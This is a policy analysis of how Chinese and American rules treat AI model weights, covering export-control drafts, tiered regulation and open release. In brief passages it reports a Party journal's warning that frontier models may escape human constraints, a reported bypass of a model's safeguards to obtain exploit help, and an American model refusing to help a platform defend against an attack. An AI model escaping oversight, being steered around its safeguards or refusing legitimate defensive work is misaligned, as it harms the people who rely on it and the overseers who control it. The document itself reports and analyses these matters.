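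Breaking these promises carries no legal penalty, but the promises may be an early sign of regulation. The industry alliance works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### The frontier framework from Shanghai

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025, is the Chinese guidance that deals most directly with dangerous capabilities. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. Its publishers are Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

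The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable risk. A developer can release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

A model's checkpoints still exist after a company suspends work on it, so the danger remains. If the Hangzhou company stopped work on a model that could design a pathogen, an employee could still copy the checkpoints and post them online. Suspension, the framework's strictest response, would therefore only work if the company protected those files at least as well as the files of a model it intended to sell.

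The framework is voluntary, so other developers do not have to follow it. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of observations from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also develops competing models, so a rival would have a commercial reason to refuse it access to unreleased weights.

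The contributors differ on how much attention Chinese developers pay to such risks. Graylin reports that leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of following government rules, and that regulators still care most about content. Triolo sees a major change in thinking since 2025 and a growing network of specialist institutions. The two accounts are compatible, since Triolo writes mostly about research institutes and Graylin about companies and regulators. Graylin's account matters more for weights because companies hold most of them. If companies do little more than the rules require, guidance that leaves out weight security is unlikely to improve it.

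### Proposals for tiers and a negative list

Several Chinese scholars want the law to treat models differently according to their capabilities. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at a meeting that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court convened in May 2026. The last column shows how the tiers would apply to the Hangzhou model.

| Technology | Chen's proposed treatment | When it might cover the Hangzhou model |
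| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic and general-purpose | Filing with a regulator | It is close to models that anyone can download |
| Strategic and frontier | Security assessment and substantive export controls | It is well ahead of those models |
| Core, bearing on national security | No open release in principle, or a limited one under strict control | Tests show that it can break into well-defended networks |

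The scheme would suit model weights because officials would assess a model before its release, when they could still stop the weights from spreading. Its weakness is the boundary between the tiers. The regulator would need a quick way to move models to a lower tier as they age, and "bearing on national security" is vague enough to cover both dangerous models and merely valuable ones.

Chen's three tiers, as Cheung and Wang describe them, regulate only release and export. A ban on releasing the most sensitive models would make it more important to protect them from theft, which assessments do not prevent. The top tier would therefore also need a security standard for stored weights, perhaps one that limited copies and network traffic.

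Huang Li proposes a negative list of models whose weights developers may not publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone find weaknesses in computer systems or work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons.

The weapons part of this list is easier to defend than the cyber part, because few people need a model that can help make a nerve agent, while programmers look for weaknesses in their own systems every day. The cyber part, read literally, would cover most strong programming models, as would the export draft's malicious-code entry if read broadly. A better test would measure how much a model adds to what attackers can already do with published models.

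A ban can also deprive the victim of a cyber incident of a tool it needs immediately, though the evidence here is a single case. In the same collection as Graylin and Triolo, Kristy Loke describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, defended itself with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 during a 2026 incident that involved OpenAI. An American proprietary model had refused to help.

A negative list would also depend on tests that can miss dangerous abilities. If testers fail to get a model to design a toxin, a more skilled team may still succeed, or may train the ability into the model after its release. The regulator would therefore need a wide safety margin and would sometimes ban harmless models.

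Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, writing in June 2026, put more weight on the benefits of openness. They argue that the owner of a closed model, even a domestic one, can cut off a country that relies on it. They also see a diplomatic benefit, since countries that adopt Chinese models may also accept Chinese technical standards. Zhang nevertheless supports tiered regulation.

The argument about dependence shows only that important users need their own copy of the weights. A ministry could get a copy under a contract that forbids the developer from withdrawing it. The diplomatic argument does require wide access, but the effect of that access is uncertain because a foreign developer can download a Chinese model, retrain it and ignore the standards that were supposed to come with it.

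A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that China may not need any of these controls yet. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This is reasonable for a model with 2.4 trillion parameters today, but less so for a small model specialised in biology. The argument will also become weaker for large models as hardware gets cheaper, since published weights stay available. Criminals can also rent computers or steal access to them.

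So far, the government has acted more in line with the engineer's view. Webster points out that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and infers that officials did not consider them unacceptably risky. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could change their minds, but notes that a joint US–UK government analysis found that recent top Chinese models lag significantly in offensive cyber ability. Loke expects Beijing to keep exploring risk tiers, pre-release testing and post-release monitoring, and sees little incentive for a blanket ban on open models.

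### Progress towards an AI law

China still has no general AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but the 2025 plan left it out. In June 2025, according to HSF Kramer, representatives from the National People's Congress proposed a law that would grade AI risks and set out legal duties for each stage of a system's life. Scholars have written their own drafts, including a *Model Law on Artificial Intelligence* from a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Cheung and Wang stress that the *Model Law* is independent research that the legislature did not commission.

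Geopolitechs was sceptical of such efforts in September 2025, writing that the government had become much more cautious about new AI rules and that academic debates seemed to have little influence on policy. The export draft of October 2026 has since shown that ministries are willing to set different rules for different models, though it treats open release more leniently than Chen's scheme would.

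On 3 November 2026, the planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, 2026, *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*). No official draft appears to have come out by early December. A bill would still have to pass the legislature, whose Standing Committee normally considers a bill three times before voting.

Standards for the whole life cycle could close the largest gap in the current AI rules, the period between the first checkpoint and the public launch. The Hangzhou model is in that period now. If the new standards applied from the start of training, the company might have to account for every copy of its weights before it had any users. If they followed the 2023 measures and applied only to public services, the unreleased model's protection would still depend on the general cybersecurity and data laws.

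## Whether the rules treat weights as assets or as hazards

The Hangzhou company's duties often depend on vague tests, such as whether a leak "may directly endanger" national security. An official who thinks of weights as national property may interpret such a test differently from one who thinks of them as a dangerous tool. Most of the binding rules fit the asset reading at least as well as the hazard reading. The best support for the hazard reading comes from officials' public explanations and a few entries in the draft catalogue. Neither reading easily explains China's lenient treatment of open release, which fits better with a third view, that weights are a kind of infrastructure and China gains influence by spreading them.

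### The arguments for each reading

Rong states the asset reading most bluntly, writing that the October draft began a stage in which "technology sovereignty" comes first and that the catalogue determines which technologies are "national core assets". Cui Fan, the trade law professor, made a more economic argument to Global Times, saying that the catalogue protects China's economic and technological rights and interests and that regular updates help prevent cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked". He also complained that certain countries restrict Chinese research while forcing technology transfers on China. On this view, when a foreign company buys a Chinese developer, China loses the same years of work whether or not the model could hurt anyone.

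MOFCOM's spokesperson made the main official case for the hazard reading in the ministry's press answers of 16 October. The spokesperson said that AI tools for generating malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that "non-state actors or malicious entities" who obtained them could endanger both China and humanity. The stated aims were to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. Chinese academics had made a similar argument in March in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, 2026), a collection of essays on the misuse of frontier AI by terrorists and international criminal groups.

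In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by Qing Yuan (2026). Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could threaten human survival. The essay also described automated attacks in 2026 in which criminals used AI against water and power systems in several cities.

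Advocates of the influence reading hold that a model is worth more to China if thousands of foreign developers build on it than if it is kept secret. At the Supreme People's Court meeting in May, Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty", according to Cheung and Wang. Zhang Huibin describes the international benefit as "using technology to carry rules". Cheung and Wang compare the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founders in July, with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank that China launched a decade earlier. The new organization mainly offers access to models, whereas the bank offered finance.

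### What brings weights under control

If two Chinese companies train models with identical abilities, but only one uses important data from government surveys, the draft catalogue could require an export licence for that model but not for the other. A recipient could do the same harm with either model's abilities, so the licence protects the Chinese data that one of them might reveal. The data entries also refer only to China's data, so a model trained on another country's secret pathogen research would not meet them, however dangerous it was.

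The interim registration duty in MOFCOM's announcement depends largely on ownership and licensing. A foreign takeover triggers the duty, which closely fits treating weights as assets, because a takeover changes who profits from the model and who controls it, even if the weights never move.

It is harder to tell whether the draft's size and computation thresholds treat weights as assets or as hazards, because larger models tend to be both more valuable and more capable of harm. The thresholds can also miss a model that is dangerous in one specialized area. Zhou Li (2026) reports in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 ranked first in the world on a CyberGym test of finding software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 has 743 billion parameters, little more than a third of the draft's size threshold. About 40 billion are active per token, so the model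 would have needed some 417 trillion training tokens to reach the computation threshold.

An unpublished successor of the same size might therefore need a licence only because of its ranking, its training data or the separate entry on finding vulnerabilities. One test does not show that GLM-5.3 is the most dangerous model in the world, and top Chinese models were well behind in offensive cyber ability in the US–UK analysis that Webster cites. Still, a rule meant mainly to contain cyber risk would probably be based on a direct measure of that ability.

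The draft's malicious-code entry treats technology as a hazard, because it covers technology for what it can do to a victim, regardless of who owns it or what data went into it. The table shows which reading best fits each of the main rules.

| Rule | What brings weights within it | Best fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity Law and MLPS | Storage on a network; the level depends on harm | Both |
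| Important and core data | Harm from a leak or misuse | Both |
| State secrets law | Official classification, based on damage to the state | Both |
| Counter-espionage law | A link to national security and a foreign party | Both |
| Trade secret law | Commercial value and secrecy | Asset |
| Export Control Law, Article 12 | Suspected weapons use, terrorism or a threat to national security | Hazard |
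| Draft catalogue: data entries | Training on China's important or core data | Asset |
| Draft catalogue: size, computation and ranking | Scale or world-leading ability | Mostly asset |
| Draft catalogue: malicious code | Ability to produce attacks | Hazard |
| Interim registration | Foreign ownership, control or licensing | Asset |
| Investment reviews | Foreign control, or investment abroad | Mostly asset |
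| Decree No. 841, Article 4 | An export violation that may endanger industrial or technological security | Asset |
| Automatic licensing of open releases | Publication of restricted weights | Influence |
| Generative AI measures | A service to the public in China | Neither; mainly content control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Advice on misuse and loss of control | Mostly hazard |

Four of the rules fit both readings because they measure harm whatever its source. The important-data standard, for instance, covers both lost competitiveness and help for attackers. The Hangzhou company could reach the same classification under either reading, but its precautions would differ. It might lend the weights quite freely to a trusted Chinese partner if its main worry were a foreign competitor, but if it were mainly worried about a dangerous capability, the partner's security would matter as much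 as its nationality.

Of the rules already in force, Article 12 of the Export Control Law most clearly treats weights as hazards. But it depends on what the exporter knows or should know, so it would be hard to apply to an open release, where the company never learns who receives the weights.

### The reasons officials give

MOFCOM's security language about AI is weaker evidence for the hazard reading because the ministry uses similar language about solar panels. The same announcement covers solar manufacturing, which the ministry justified by citing the growing use of solar technology in aerospace, defence and unmanned equipment. One entry is engineering technology for polysilicon production lines that can make at least 30,000 tonnes a year, which give their owner a cost advantage but would be of little use to a terrorist.

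The biomedical entries more clearly reflect both motives. The ministry would ban exports of certain pathogen technology to protect biological security, which fits the hazard reading. It would also ban exports of cell and gene therapy platforms with "independent intellectual property", although ownership doesn't affect how much harm a platform could do. Chinese companies could still license these platforms to foreigners, so the ban would mainly stop them from giving up ownership.

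Some of the official vocabulary is ambiguous too. The ministry says it wants to prevent technology from getting "out of control" (失控) and spreading improperly (扩散). In AI safety, loss of control usually means that humans can no longer stop a system, but the Chinese phrase could also describe technology that the state no longer controls. Webster cites a similar observation by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment about Xi Jinping's July speech. As for spreading, a solar executive told Global Times that "disorderly proliferation" could make new technologies lose their "iterative momentum", a worry about losing a commercial lead.

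Qing Yuan's warning is harder to explain as disguised economic policy, because talk of human extinction does little to protect a company's market. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Qiushi's website republished the passage on 27 November, so it was probably not an editor's oversight. Jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for AI development to slow down.

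The essay does not call for restrictions on weights either. Qing Yuan recommends better monitoring, testing, early warning and emergency response, and wants developers to share safety tools as open source. The essay criticises countries that repeatedly impose unilateral export controls, although China had published its own draft controls a month earlier. It blames open tools for some harms, such as mass-produced false content, and says flaws in widely used open models hurt companies in dozens of countries in 2026. But it attributes the delay in limiting that damage to conflicting rules on reporting and disclosing flaws.

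Other evidence suggests that Chinese officials take both misuse and loss of control seriously. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, said in 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) that China had released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026 and that it named both risks. If he is right, the 2025 version is no longer the latest. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. That fear helps explain China's strict rules on public chatbots, but it is a weaker reason to stop weights from going abroad.

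The official explanations are good evidence that the hazard reading has support inside the government and the Party, but weaker evidence that it determined the details of the rules. Most of those details would be much the same if the only aim were to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands.

### Whom the authorities have acted against

The best-known interventions concern technology, companies or people moving towards the United States. The catalogue's 2020 entry on recommendation algorithms gave China a say in the sale of TikTok, and the government later undid Meta's purchase of Manus. The reported travel limits applied to prominent entrepreneurs and researchers. In each case, a foreign rival might have gained something China wanted to keep.

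There appears to be no public case of the authorities punishing a Chinese developer for publishing a dangerous model or for guarding its weights badly. Kimi K3 is a useful example. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to Cheung and Wang. Officials were already discussing limits on the most advanced models with other AI companies that month. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters by Zhou's figures, well above the size threshold that the ministries proposed in October. If officials had urgently wanted to contain models of that size, they had time to act.

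The public record is a biased sample, though, because a large acquisition attracts reporters, while a phone call that persuades a developer not to publish a model may leave no trace. Alibaba, for example, kept its Qwen 3 Max model closed. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports that the company's technical team wanted to release the weights in full, while its managers cared more about revenue from paid access. That explanation is believable, but outsiders would probably have heard much the same story if a regulator had quietly asked for caution.

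Other decisions, such as individual notices about important data and the classification of state secrets, are private by design. The known cases show that the authorities will act to keep AI technology from leaving China, but not how often officials have quietly stopped the release of a dangerous model.

### Why China lets developers publish their weights

The draft would not restrict weights that are already published and, as Caixin reports, would offer automatic licences for new open releases. This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with either main reading. A state that feared misuse of weights would restrict publication first, because nobody can recall the files, while one that only wanted to guard a valuable technology would not let its owner give it to every competitor.

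A supporter of the hazard reading could answer, in line with Webster's inference, that officials do not yet think any published model is dangerous enough. The malicious-code entry would also limit open release, because it is a ban. But automatic licensing would be available for restricted models whatever their abilities. Unless the detailed rules add a safety review, officials would have little time to find out what a new model can do.

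The asset reading can also explain why China would block a takeover but tolerate publication, if the asset China most wants to keep is its ability to make the next model. The Hangzhou company would keep its engineers, training code and unreleased work if it published its weights, and every Chinese company could use the model too. If Meta bought the company, Meta would get all three and could keep later models to itself. The asset reading does not explain why publishing the weights would need only an automatic licence when installing them at one bank in Singapore would need an ordinary one.

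Supporters of open release offer several reasons why China might actively want it.

**Shortage of computing power.** Cheung and Wang report that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. AI spending in 2025 came to at least $350 billion at the four largest US technology companies and less than $40 billion at their Chinese counterparts. A developer that publishes its weights lets other people supply the machines and contribute improvements. Webster says Chinese start-ups struggle to serve users and train their next models with the chips they have.

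This explains the companies' behaviour well, but it fits some better than others. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba publishes some models and withholds others. Zhipu's product director, Li Zixuan, gave more commercial reasons for openness, saying that publishing made a company famous and that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API. For companies to publish their models, the state only had to decide not to stop them.

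Cheung and Wang relay Liang's estimate that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so Chinese chipmakers badly need to get more out of their hardware. With the weights, they can tune their chips and software directly to a leading model. But DeepSeek could get most of this benefit by giving its weights to ten Chinese chipmakers under contract, without publishing them worldwide.

**Gaining influence abroad** does require wide access. Developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face by March 2026, and Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Qwen. The draft's promised help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization fits the same aim. But users who can retrain their own copies need not follow China's lead, so China probably has more influence where developers depend on its next release, cloud services or engineers.

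A criminal group could rent the hardware to run these models for little money, which weakens the Zhipu engineer's argument that most people lack the hardware to threaten China. At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 would take up about 372 gigabytes and Kimi K3 about 1.4 terabytes. If the group rented chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each for two dollars an hour, it could fit GLM-5.3 on four of them for $8 an hour, with room left for the model's working memory. Kimi K3 would need at least eight, at $16 an hour. Serving millions of users would cost far more, but an attacker looking for one way into a hospital network would not need to do that.

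**Open weights help defenders.** Yuyuan Tantian argues that testing a model for risks takes far less computing power than training it, so many more institutions can take part if the weights are public. This gives people worried about hazards a reason to favour openness. The argument is strongest for flaws that defenders can fix, such as a backdoor in a widely used model. It is weaker for dangerous skills, because a tester who discovers after publication that a model can design a toxin cannot remove that ability from everyone's copies. For such skills, the developer could give outside testers access before deciding whether to publish.

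The pursuit of influence abroad is the best of these explanations for the draft's leniency towards open release, because it most clearly requires worldwide publication. The shortage of computing power helps explain why companies want to publish, and confidence that China can cope with the risks may explain why officials let them. That confidence may be reasonable for political dissent. Webster argues that identity checks and monitoring would make it hard for someone running a model at home to reach many Chinese people online unnoticed, whichever model they used. But Chinese identity checks would do much less to stop a foreign criminal from using the weights against a Chinese company.

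These reasons could all weaken. Chinese companies may get enough chips to prefer selling access, and a serious attack using a Chinese open model could change how officials view publication. The Hangzhou company should therefore not base its business plan on automatic licensing until the final rules appear. Even then, it should expect officials' treatment of its next model to depend partly on how people have used earlier ones.

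### How American controls mix the same motives

The United States tried to control weights before China did. Its January 2025 diffusion rule would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world, but would not have covered published weights. Companies never had to comply with the rule. Cheung and Wang say the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it.

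The American rule exempted published weights, which makes it look much like China's draft. It is just as hard to explain by fear of misuse alone, because a criminal can do as much with a published model as with a stolen closed model of the same ability. The two schemes differed more over destinations, since the American rule's conditions depended on where the weights were going.

At first sight, the American order of June 2026 was much closer to a pure hazard measure. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's lawyers report that the order followed concerns that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Someone who used that method could get help finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United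 States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

But the order's legal basis also reflected rivalry between states. One of its two grounds was the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. The other was a power over emerging technologies essential to national security, which could cover a technology because it is valuable, dangerous or both. The nationality test also fits poorly with a concern about misuse, because an American criminal can attack a hospital as easily as a foreign criminal can.

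The government began to relax the order on 26 June, when it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and withdrew it on 30 June. According to a summary of the conditions in the weekly trade bulletin of Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards and release procedures for future models, and to report malicious activity. These conditions address what users might do with the models rather than whether competitors can obtain the technology.

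The two countries' measures differ most clearly in how they treat hosted access. American officials treated an answer sent to a foreign user as an export, although the weights never left Anthropic's control. Mayer Brown's lawyers call this novel, because the department had long held that remote use of software is not an export. China's draft exempts hosted access to restricted models, even if foreign users ask them about software flaws.
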